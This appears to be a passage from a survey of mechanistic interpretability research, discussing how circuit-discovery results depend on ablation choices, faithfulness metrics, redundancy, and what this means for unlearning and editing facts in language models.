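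Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy above 99%, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. So no single edge is necessary, but each pair is a breaking set. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three edges from the search, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full set of sentences. They did find good circuits without these edges when every sentence had the names in the same order. But if Mary always comes first, a circuit can succeed by copying the first name, without detecting that John occurs twice.

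### Can different circuits carry out the same mechanism?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines circuits for a copying task. Each prompt contains five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model has to continue with the sixth. The researchers drew the words from four frequency ranges, plus a mixed set, which made five conditions. They ran a greedy search three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

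Circuits from different conditions differed in their edges. In the largest model, they shared on average 37% of the edges that appeared in either circuit. Two searches under the same condition, with freshly drawn words, gave circuits that shared only 39%, so most of the variation had little to do with word frequency.

The circuits also worked on each other's prompts, with accuracy averaging only 2 or 3 percentage points lower than on their own. In the largest model, however, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on common words, while circuits found with common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger, which may explain the difference.

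The edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71% of a full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in all but the smallest model. The heads known to perform copying were concentrated in the common part. The circuits therefore have much the same structure at the level of heads but differ in the edges between components.

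When we test the part that the circuits share, its accuracy is 22 to 85 percentage points higher if we keep all the outgoing connections of every component in it than if we keep only the selected edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats this gain as inflation, because keeping every connection restores edges that the search did not select.

As a further check, the researchers transferred the residual stream at the final position from one prompt to another, and the model almost always gave the answer to the source prompt. This worked equally well within and between frequency ranges. However, the researchers made these transfers in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer, so the transfers would probably succeed whatever mechanism had produced that answer.

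The researchers also trained small transformers to use one route for copying and another for recalling memorized answers. Circuits for the two routes overlapped little and did not transfer, so the method can detect separate mechanisms that operate on different prompts. It would not detect two mechanisms that both operate on every prompt, as $A$ and $B$ do in the OR network. The results therefore show that circuits for different word frequencies can have different edges without being different mechanisms, but they do not show that the model has only one copying mechanism.

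Different circuits sometimes reflect different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences, and finds that a circuit for one variant often fails on another.

### Three sources of multiplicity

Researchers can end up with several circuits for three reasons:

- **Redundancy in the model.** The network contains several sets of components that can each produce the behavior. An exhaustive search with a perfect test would still find them all.
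- **Slack in the test.** The test accepts circuits that differ from the model in ways it does not measure.
- **Randomness in the search.** The algorithm returns a different circuit when the order of testing, the random seed or the sample of prompts changes.

Randomness affects which circuit a researcher finds, but it does not make a circuit sufficient. We can measure its effect by repeating the search and changing only the random choices. Chen and colleagues did this with Conmy and colleagues' greedy algorithm, varying only the order in which it tested heads within a layer. The circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 appeared in every run.

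We can check whether circuits differ because the test is too loose by making it stricter and seeing whether they become more alike. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues first rewarded circuits only for choosing the right name, and the least similar pair shared 6% of their combined edges. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the least similar pair shared 34%. Much of the apparent variety had therefore come from the looser test.

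A low threshold can also make alternative circuits more common. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three small language models questions such as who killed the father of *The Lion King*'s main character. Overwriting a few neurons with their values from the simpler question of who the main character is could change the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets.

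In 17 of the 28 cases where all 12 neurons together changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it too. This happened in 13 of 15 cases when the model's original preference was below 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 when it was stronger. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cutoff after seeing some of the data, so the comparison is exploratory. The subsets are breaking sets for "Scar", since they are sufficient to change the answer rather than to produce it, so finding two separate ones is not evidence of two separate sufficient circuits.

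Redundancy is the hardest of the possible reasons for multiple sufficient circuits to establish. One test for two circuits is to remove the parts unique to each from the intact model, first separately and then together. If the behavior survives either removal alone but not both together, the two sets of parts can replace each other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which makes a similar threefold distinction, does not run such a test and concludes that its results are consistent with redundancy but do not prove it.

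### Searching for the whole family

Instead of choosing one minimal circuit, we can try to find them all. Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with a server that goes down if its power supply fails, if both of its disks fail, or if one disk and the processor fail. There are four minimal sufficient sets of faults: the power supply alone, both disks, and either disk with the processor. A search that simply prefers small sets would find the power supply and stop. (Tsui and colleagues call these sets "minimal witnesses", which is unrelated to witnesses in the theory of actual causation.)

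Their method trains a program to propose sets in groups, and a test accepts or rejects each set. It assumes that sufficiency is monotonic, so an accepted set $S_i$ guarantees that every larger set containing it is sufficient too. Write $\uparrow S_i$ for $S_i$ and all those larger sets, and $U_{-i}$ for everything that the other accepted proposals guarantee. The reward for proposing $S_i$ is

$$A_i = \mu(\uparrow S_i \setminus U_{-i})$$

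where $\mu$ is a weighted count of sets. A proposal therefore earns credit only for what the others do not already cover.

Suppose the program proposes the power supply, the power supply with disk 1, and the two disks together. If all 16 combinations of faults count equally, the rewards are 4/16, 0 and 2/16. The second proposal gets no reward because the power supply alone already covers it, while the pair of disks is rewarded as a real alternative.

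On logic formulas with an average of 18.1 minimal sufficient sets, the method found 12.1 of them, or 67%. The best competing learning methods found about 24%.

Tsui and colleagues then applied it to multiple-choice questions in ten subjects, using Qwen3-1.7B, which has 476 components (attention heads and MLP blocks). They found about nine circuits per subject. For three subjects, they show families of 14, 10 and 8 circuits. The circuits in the family of 14 used 189 components in total, but only 7 appeared in every circuit.

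Nobody knows how many circuits the complete families contain, so we cannot say what share the method found. The researchers checked only that no single component was superfluous, and adding components can destroy sufficiency in this model, so the circuits are locally minimal but not necessarily subset-minimal by the stricter definitions in the previous section.

The circuits also generalized poorly. The search accepted a circuit only if it closed at least 80% of the gap between the fully ablated model's predictions and the intact model's, but on new questions the circuits closed an average of 38%. Some of the variety among the circuits may therefore come from fitting the questions used in the search.

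### Replies to non-uniqueness

Suppose a network outputs 1 when $P$ and at least two of $A$, $B$ and $D$ are working. Its three minimal sufficient circuits are $\{P,A,B\}$, $\{P,A,D\}$ and $\{P,B,D\}$. Removing any one of these circuits entirely ends the behavior, so each is also necessary as a set.

| What we report | Sufficient? | Necessary? | Anything superfluous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One circuit, such as $\{P,A,B\}$ | Yes | As a set | No |
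| The intersection, $\{P\}$ | No | Individually | No |
| The union, $\{P,A,B,D\}$ | Yes | As a set | Yes, any one of $A$, $B$ and $D$ |
| The family of three circuits | Each circuit is | Each as a set | Not within any circuit |
| $P$ and a variable $M$ for "at least two of $A$, $B$ and $D$" | Yes | Each individually | No |

One response is to add criteria. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for leaving a component out. Wang and colleagues' completeness test does something similar. $\{P,A,B\}$ fails the test because it leaves out $D$, just as $\{A,B\}$ failed in the two-out-of-three network. Only the union passes, so this criterion restores uniqueness but gives up strict minimality.

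Some extra criteria don't help us choose between the circuits. Choosing the smallest leaves a three-way tie here, and Méloux and colleagues question whether one additional neuron is a good reason to reject an otherwise valid explanation. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that small changes to the examples won't change the circuit. That would reduce randomness, but a search that always broke ties alphabetically would return $\{P,A,B\}$ every time without giving us any reason to prefer it.

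One option is to report the intersection or the union of the circuits. The intersection contains the individually necessary components but cannot produce the behavior. In the two-out-of-three network, it is empty. The union is still sufficient and includes every component that could contribute, but it does not show which ones can replace each other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends keeping the edges that appear in most searches. In our example, this gives the union, because $A$, $B$ and $D$ each appear in two of the three circuits.

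**Reporting the family** gives the most information. From it we can work out that $P$ is individually necessary, that the other three components are relevant, and that any two of those three are enough alongside $P$. But families can be very large, and missing members lead to mistakes. If a search found only $\{P,A,B\}$ and $\{P,A,D\}$, $A$ would wrongly appear necessary. Similarly, the 7 components common to the 14 circuits in Qwen are only candidates for necessity, because an undiscovered circuit might work without them.

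**One option is to use a coarser description.** As in the OR network, grouping the interchangeable components into a variable $M$ gives a single explanation that satisfies all three criteria. Here this works only if we specify that two components are enough, which a label such as "the group $A$, $B$, $D$" would not do.

Real components rarely fit such a rule exactly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* objects that causal abstraction cannot grade partly correct explanations because it requires an exact match. Coarser circuits can also be less specific to the behavior. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of whole components are consistent within a task, but that removing them damages other tasks just as much. It also finds that removing circuits made of neurons does more specific damage, but that few neurons recur across examples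 of the same task.

One response is to accept several explanations as correct. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which make the same predictions. On a pragmatic view, it may be enough that an explanation helps us predict or control the network. Philosophers who accept multiple explanations usually mean explanations that differ in aim or level of detail, but Méloux and colleagues held both fixed.

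Even so, the three circuits in our example conflict only if we treat each one as a complete list of the components involved. Each correctly identifies a minimal set of components that can produce the output. But someone who read $\{P,A,B\}$ as a complete list would wrongly expect the network to fail without $A$.

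## How far do the verdicts depend on how parts are removed and scored?

Whether a network fails without $A$ depends on what we replace $A$'s output with. We have to replace it with something, because later components always receive a value from $A$, even if that value is zero. Suppose $A$ outputs 2 on a prompt, and the behavior depends on the next component, which switches on only if it receives at least 1. Setting $A$ to 0 stops the behavior, but setting it to its average over other prompts does not if that average is 1. $A$ is therefore necessary relative to zero but not relative to its average.

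### Why this rather than that?

Philosophers met the same problem in ordinary explanations. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton points out that many why-questions have the form "Why this rather than that?", and that the answer depends on the "that", called the foil. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. The government's failure to store food may explain why India had a famine when other countries did not.

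People often leave the foil unstated. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered "because that's where the money is". Besch and Gerstenberg, in *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*, point out that Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed them at all. In their experiment, people's guesses about the intended foil closely followed what other participants thought could have happened instead. Someone who reads that a head is necessary may likewise assume a foil that the researchers never tested.

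Lipton also argues that a good answer must cite a difference between the two cases, meaning a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. Activation patching likewise detects only differences between the two prompts. David Lewis had proposed instead that the answer should cite a cause of the event that would not have caused the foil. Suppose Smith and Jones both have syphilis, but only Smith develops paresis, one of its complications. Smith's syphilis meets Lewis's condition, because it caused his paresis and would not have caused paresis in Jones. But it doesn't explain why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, because Jones had syphilis too.

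Lipton says we would ideally compare Smith with himself in a world where he stayed healthy. We can't observe that world, so we compare him with Jones instead. With a neural network, we can run the same prompt again and change one activation, but we still have to choose the new value, which we take from a corrupted prompt.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes a view on which causal claims always have the form "$c$ rather than $c^*$ causes $e$ rather than $e^*$". A patching experiment specifies all four terms. For example, a layer's activation for the Eiffel Tower, rather than its activation for the Colosseum, causes "Paris" rather than "Rome". The corrupted prompt determines $c^*$, and the logit difference determines $e^*$. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB* that if we replace one of the names in the Mary and John sentence with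 a random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one.

Several replacements for a part may be reasonable but give different verdicts. *Causation and contrast classes* argues that a causal claim is well defined only if all the alternatives to the cause behave alike in the relevant respect. By that standard, the claim "$A$ is necessary" in the opening example is not well defined until we say which replacement we mean.

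### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices behind any ablation experiment:

- how finely to divide the network;
- whether to replace a component's whole output, single edges or entire paths;
- which replacement values to use;
- which token positions to ablate;
- whether to noise or denoise;
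- whether to change the circuit or its complement.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same choices. They then retested Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary and John sentences. The circuit had originally scored 87%.

| Change to the experiment | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use values from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
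| Ablate at every token position instead of specific ones | Lower |
| Average over more reference sentences | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Some combinations of choices gave scores above 100%, and others below 0%. The median was well above 100% when Miller and colleagues ablated edges at specific positions, which they considered the closest match to the circuit Wang and colleagues described.

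The last row of the table concerns only whether to average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 2 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 1.5/2.25, or 67%, while the average of the two ratios, 50% and 200%, is 125%. A prompt on which the model barely prefers one name over the other can produce a very large ratio, which is probably why a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Even the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so a good average can hide many prompts on which the circuit and the model differ.

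Other choices change what the circuit has to explain. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a short program, so its workings are known exactly. One edge carries only information about each token's position, which is the same for every prompt of a given length. The edge is superfluous if its value is replaced with the value from another prompt, since nothing changes, but necessary if its value is replaced with zero, since that destroys the information. Three search algorithms had seemed to make mistakes on such models because they used values from other prompts, while the answer key was based on zeros. When Miller and colleagues used the matching answer key and ablated edges throughout, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

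The same reasoning helps explain why circuits like Wang's do so badly under zero ablation, which also removes the information that a name should come next. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation for those who want to take that behavior as given.

### Statistical tests for six circuits

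Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the three criteria into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence**, for sufficiency: the circuit and the model should outperform each other about equally often.
- **Independence**, for necessity: once we remove the circuit, the score of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the intact model's score.
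- **Minimality**: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

They tested two circuits in compiled models and four that researchers had found in trained models. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
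| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later end year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2 small, whereas the repeated-sequence and docstring circuits come from toy transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the Mary and John circuit, and about half of those in the end-year circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

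These verdicts also depend on how the tests define each criterion. A circuit that scores 0.001 below the model on every prompt fails the equivalence test, while one that scores 3 points too high on half the prompts and 3 points too low on the rest passes. The independence test can also pass a circuit that isn't necessary. In the OR network, removing $A$ leaves the output at 1 whenever the input is 1. Both scores are then constant, and therefore statistically independent, so $A$ passes even though removing it has no effect. In both tests, a circuit passes unless the data reveal a failure, so small samples make passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the tests miss a real failure.

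They also compared the circuits with random ones, an easier standard. The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many edges as the whole model. Removing any of the four circuits also did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size drawn from its complement.

In GPT-2, however, removing the whole model did less damage than removing only the circuit, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found for attention heads. Shi and colleagues saw this when they replaced the removed parts with values from corrupted prompts, but not when they replaced them with zeros. A removal effect above 100% therefore depends on the replacement values, not on the circuit alone.

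### Resampled and reworded prompts

More recent work has tested how much circuits change when the prompts change. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the exact noising effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half its average. When they used a fast gradient-based estimate of the effect instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

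Méloux and colleagues then drew new samples from the same prompts and repeated the search on each. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of the resulting circuits shared an average of 56% of the edges that appeared in either circuit. Circuits from newly generated prompts shared 79%, and circuits from paraphrased prompts shared 80%, although the paraphrasing test covered only two of the tasks. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 80% across at least 100 resamplings.

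Variation between prompts doesn't fully explain this instability. If an edge's effect has a standard deviation of half its average, 100 independent prompts are enough to estimate the average to within about 5%. Small errors can still move an edge across the cutoff for inclusion, and the gradient estimates add more noise.

Settings also affected which circuit an algorithm found. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, two settings of one algorithm produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges for the end-year task, with only 3 edges in common. Each circuit disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts, so their error rates gave little reason to prefer either. For the Mary and John sentences, the circuits had at most 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least about 70% of prompts. Because these circuits matched the model so poorly, their instability is weak evidence about how stable good circuits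 would be.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests whether a circuit still works when the task stays the same but the prompts differ in wording, complexity or subject matter. In only 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit worked as well on the other's prompts as the other's own circuit did, allowing for sampling noise. In 86 pairs only one circuit transferred this well, and in 7 neither did. Some of these shortfalls may be small, but others are large. On prompts that list which object is in which box, a circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 for faithfulness on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

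One faithful circuit can also combine separate mechanisms, so the opposite mistake is possible too. The study searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using a mix of arithmetic prompts and prompts about boxes.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

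The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit for that task alone, and 98% of its edges came from one or both of the single-task circuits. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that all the prompts use the same mechanism. A minimality test on the mixed prompts might not reveal separate mechanisms either, because removing an edge that only one task needs would still lower the average score.

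### States that no prompt produces

Even with fixed prompts, an intervention may put the network into a state it would never reach by itself. Taking the replacement value from another prompt doesn't rule this out, because the combination of old and new values may never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the activations of two neurons always lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 around zero. If we take the first neuron's value from $(1, 0)$ and the second neuron's from $(0, 1)$, the result is $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the circle.

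The difference is harmless if later computation ignores it. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a normally inactive part of the network that then affects the output. In their example, three units feed a score, and a positive score means class A. They try to turn class B inputs into class A by adding the average difference between the two classes.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
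|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first case, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second case, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention succeeds in both cases, but in the first it works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. A researcher who looked only at the score would wrongly conclude that the intervention had used the network's normal route to class A.

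When Grant and colleagues move the altered activations in the first case to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations, the score falls to 0. They take this as confirmation that the unnatural state was responsible. But the nearest mixture is the exact average of the two class A cases, which is not a natural state either. The average scores 0 although both cases score above 0, so even an average of examples from the right class can fail to represent that class.

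Unnatural states can mislead us about both sufficiency and necessity. A component may look sufficient because restoring it activates a hidden pathway. It may look necessary because replacing it disrupts later components, even though they could have worked without the information it normally carries. Grant and colleagues found unnatural activations with three common intervention methods, but they stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong. They had no general way to tell harmful cases from harmless ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) takes up this problem and notes that in a real network we don't know which interventions succeed for the right reason.

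### When a circuit outperforms the model

A further choice is how to score a circuit that does better than the whole network. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues describe in *MIB*, compares circuit-finding methods with two scores. Both start from a version of faithfulness that sets the fully ablated network to 0 and the intact one to 1:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

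Here $m(C)$ is the circuit's average score when everything outside it is ablated, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. Each method supplies circuits $C_k$ of different sizes, where $k$ is the share of the network's edges they contain. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

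A higher CPR is better, and the best CMD is 0.

Suppose a network has four components of equal size. $A$ raises the logit difference by 3, $B$ raises it by 1, $D$ lowers it by 2, and $E$ has no effect. The intact network scores 2, and the fully ablated one scores 0. One method adds the most helpful components first, while another starts with those that have the largest effects in either direction.

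| Circuit size | Most helpful first | $f$ | Largest effects first | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $A$ | 1.5 | $A$ | 1.5 |
| 2 | $A, B$ | 2.0 | $A, D$ | 0.5 |
| 3 | $A, B, E$ | 2.0 | $A, D, B$ | 1.0 |
| 4 | All | 1.0 | All | 1.0 |

If we simply average over the four sizes, the method that puts helpful components first has a CPR of 1.63, and the other has a CPR of 1.00. Their CMDs are 0.63 and 0.25, so the ranking reverses. The circuit containing $A$ and $B$ is twice as good at the task as the network, which improves the first method's CPR but worsens its CMD.

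Mueller and colleagues consider both scores valid. CPR suits researchers who want the components that promote a behavior, and CMD suits those who want the whole algorithm, including components like GPT-2's negative name movers. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can penalize a method for correctly identifying a harmful component. In the example, a circuit containing only $D$ has an $f$ of −1, which is 2 away from the model's, even though $D$ belongs to the algorithm. The objection is fair for small circuits, which may include a harmful component but not yet the components it counteracts.

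The benchmark results also depend on whether the search and the test use the same replacement values. For the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2 small, one gradient-based method had a CMD of 0.03 when it searched with values from the benchmark's corrupted prompts and 0.29 when it searched with averages. The benchmark tests with values from corrupted prompts, so this difference doesn't show that averages are worse in general.

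### Which conflicts survive a fixed contrast and metric?

We can separate conflicts between criteria from differences in measurement if we keep the prompts, components, replacement values and metric the same and change only the criterion. In the OR network, $A$ is still sufficient but not necessary, even without measurement error.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues came close to this in a real model when they compared noising and denoising. They used the same heads, prompt pairs and logit difference for both, but the two rankings still differed. This conflict remains, though its size depends on how the prompts were corrupted. The rankings agreed much more closely when the corrupted prompts swapped the original names than when they used three unrelated names.

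Backup behavior in GPT-2 also doesn't depend on one particular replacement, since Gong and colleagues detected it with several. They disagree with Vaidyanathan and colleagues about which heads take over, but the two groups used different metrics, and the disagreement may disappear if both used the same one.

Every faithfulness score for the Mary and John circuit measured sufficiency, so the scores ranged from below 0% to above 100% because of experimental choices, not a conflict between criteria. The same is true of the edge in the compiled model that was necessary under one replacement and superfluous under another.

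Chen and colleagues' competing circuits became more alike under a stricter metric but still differed, so the looser metric explains only part of the disagreement between them.

It is still disputed whether the Mary and John circuit is minimal. All 26 heads passed Wang and colleagues' 2022 test, which let them remove other heads first. The circuit failed Shi and colleagues' 2024 test, which removes one edge at a time from the otherwise intact circuit. An edge with a backup could pass the first test and fail the second, so this difference in procedure may explain the conflicting results. But Shi and colleagues also tested edges instead of heads and used different replacement values. Finding out which difference mattered would require running both tests on the same edges with the same replacement values.

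## Does the right criterion depend on what the explanation is for?

The dispute over whether the Mary and John circuit is minimal matters little to someone who only wants to turn the behavior off. On one view, we should choose among the criteria according to what we want the explanation for, because they are suited to different questions. On the opposing view, a circuit that meets only some of the criteria is an unfinished explanation, even if it is useful.

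*Slaying the Hydra* includes a score that captures part of the stricter view. If $N$ is the noising effect of a set of components and $D$ is its denoising effect, the bottleneck score is

$$-\tau \log\left(e^{-N/\tau} + e^{-D/\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is a small positive number. The result is close to the lower of the two effects, so a set scores well only if it is both necessary and sufficient. A single input to an AND gate or an OR gate scores about 0, since it fails one of the two tests, while both inputs together score about 1.

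In the OR network, the pair does better on this score, but it is not minimal. Someone who insists on all three criteria must therefore either weaken one of them or accept that no list of components explains the network. The other view avoids this problem, but only if the criteria do suit particular purposes.

### Removing a capability

Necessity looks like the right criterion for removing a capability, because removing it requires a breaking set. *Questions on causality and responsibility arising from an outbreak*, a paper about bacterial infections in Norway, similarly argues that we can eliminate a disease by eliminating a necessary condition for it. But it adds that having blood is necessary for blood poisoning, and nobody would call that the cause. A useful removal also has to leave everything else working, which none of the three criteria requires.

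In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) built this requirement into their search. For small groups of related facts, such as that a cafe is a restaurant, they trained an on/off switch for each weight in the upper half of GPT-2's layers. The training rewarded making the model uncertain about the chosen facts, keeping its predictions the same on other facts and ordinary text, and removing few weights.

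The table gives average perplexities for seven groups of facts in GPT-2 small. A perplexity of 100 means, roughly, that the model gives the right word a probability of 1 in 100.

| What they removed | Chosen facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 162 | 73 | 38 |
| Selected weights (1.4%) | 753 | 73 | 38 |
| Random weights (1.4%) | 187 | 88 | 40 |
| Selected neurons (4.7%) | 878 | 95 | 42 |

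Removing the selected weights suppressed the chosen facts and almost nothing else, while removing whole neurons did more unintended damage. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) likewise reports that ablating individual weights works much better than ablating neurons. When Bayazit and colleagues stopped protecting other facts during the search, the perplexity of the chosen facts rose by about 21,000 and that of other facts by about 1,700. This much cruder removal would have scored higher on necessity alone.

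Searches for the same facts with different random seeds selected sets that shared only 3–4% of their weights. Removing one set raised the perplexity of the chosen facts by 379 on average. Removing three sets together raised it by 1,984, but removing only the weights common to all three raised it by 8.

Like the separate breaking sets that Yavuz found, these three sets resemble the links of a chain, which fails whichever link we cut, so they are not evidence that the model stores several copies of each fact. Removing all three sets has a larger effect than removing any one, which shows that each removal was only partial.

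The existence of several breaking sets matters a great deal to someone who wants to know where the model stores the facts, but not to someone who wants to suppress the facts, because any of the sets will do.

### Does the capability stay removed?

Bayazit and colleagues also tested whether a model could relearn what they had suppressed. They removed weights linked to certain commonsense questions, then trained the model on other questions from the same benchmark. When they trained only the output layer, accuracy on the affected questions was 14 percentage points lower than for an intact model with the same training. When they trained all the remaining weights, the gap was less than 4 points. The removed weights were therefore much less important once the rest of the model could change.

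*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compares several methods of unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge. The models all began with about 40% accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge. With every method, accuracy rose again both after brief relearning and when the researchers pushed the model's activations in a suitable direction. The paper's own method, LOCUS, slowed the recovery, and the paper describes this as resistance rather than deletion.

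A model can partly recover a removed fact without any relevant training. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) removed a fact about the Eiffel Tower from a small Qwen model and then removed two unrelated facts. The first removal reduced the probability of the right answer from about 95% to 0.01%, and the later ones raised it to 0.8%. The model still could not be said to know the fact, but the later removals had weakened the first, which had passed its test. Sufficiency is not monotonic in such a model, so a breaking set may no longer break the behavior when we remove more.

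When removing a feature doesn't stop a behavior, a redundant route may have taken over, or the feature may only accompany the behavior. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) set four features to zero while a model was running, and the unwanted behavior still occurred 88% of the time. Fine-tuning the model with those features held at zero reduced the rate to 0%. The paper attributes the failed removal to redundant circuits that compensated. However, amplifying the features had no significant effect either, which is what we would expect if they only accompanied the behavior. To show redundancy, we would have to find the other route and block both.

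Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, tested whether removals fail because they target the wrong weights. They trained two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's details change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights, so they knew where the models stored the details before anyone tried to erase them.

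Existing unlearning methods stopped the models from giving the details, but they mostly missed the right weights, and attacks could bring the details back. When Boglioni and colleagues targeted the right weights, even a simple method erased the details and resisted the attacks. This is good evidence that location matters when a fact is stored in a definite place. It doesn't show that ordinary training confines a fact to 5% of a model's weights, and facts stored redundantly are harder to target.

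### Editing a fact

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether changing a fact requires knowing where the model stores it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, can recall. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of denoising that corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to its subject. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", they added noise to "Space Needle", restored the clean activations at a few neighboring layers, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned.

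They then used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects.

Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

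ROME's high success rate makes this result less striking, because edits achieved over 96% of the possible improvement at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of only 58.5% of the variation, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The results were similar when they located facts by setting activations to zero, which is closer to a test of necessity.

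Tracing did help in choosing which word to target. It pointed to the last word of the subject, where ROME works better than at other words. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information added at others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions.

Tracing and editing both test sufficiency. Tracing tests whether restoring some activations is enough to bring back the old answer, and editing tests whether changing some weights is enough to produce a new one. So to choose an experiment, we have to decide what the intervention should be sufficient for, as well as choosing between necessity and sufficiency.

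Later studies disagree about whether locating the parts of a network behind a behavior helps in changing that behavior. Boglioni and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues that, like Hase's, found no causal link between targeting the located weights and success. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) is more optimistic. Its method, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), finds the components that look up a fact and fine-tunes only those.

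*LACUNA* suggests one way to reconcile these findings. An edit only has to override the old answer, which it can do from many places in the network, whereas erasure has to reach the stored information itself. *LACUNA* also doesn't rule out that the methods for locating knowledge are at fault. Boglioni and colleagues point out that agreement between two such methods doesn't show that either is right.

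### Predicting behavior on new inputs

Suppose a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.9 on prompts that were not used to find it. If the sample was large enough, we can expect a faithfulness of about 0.9 on further prompts from the same source. The score alone is weak evidence of the circuit's faithfulness on prompts from a different source.

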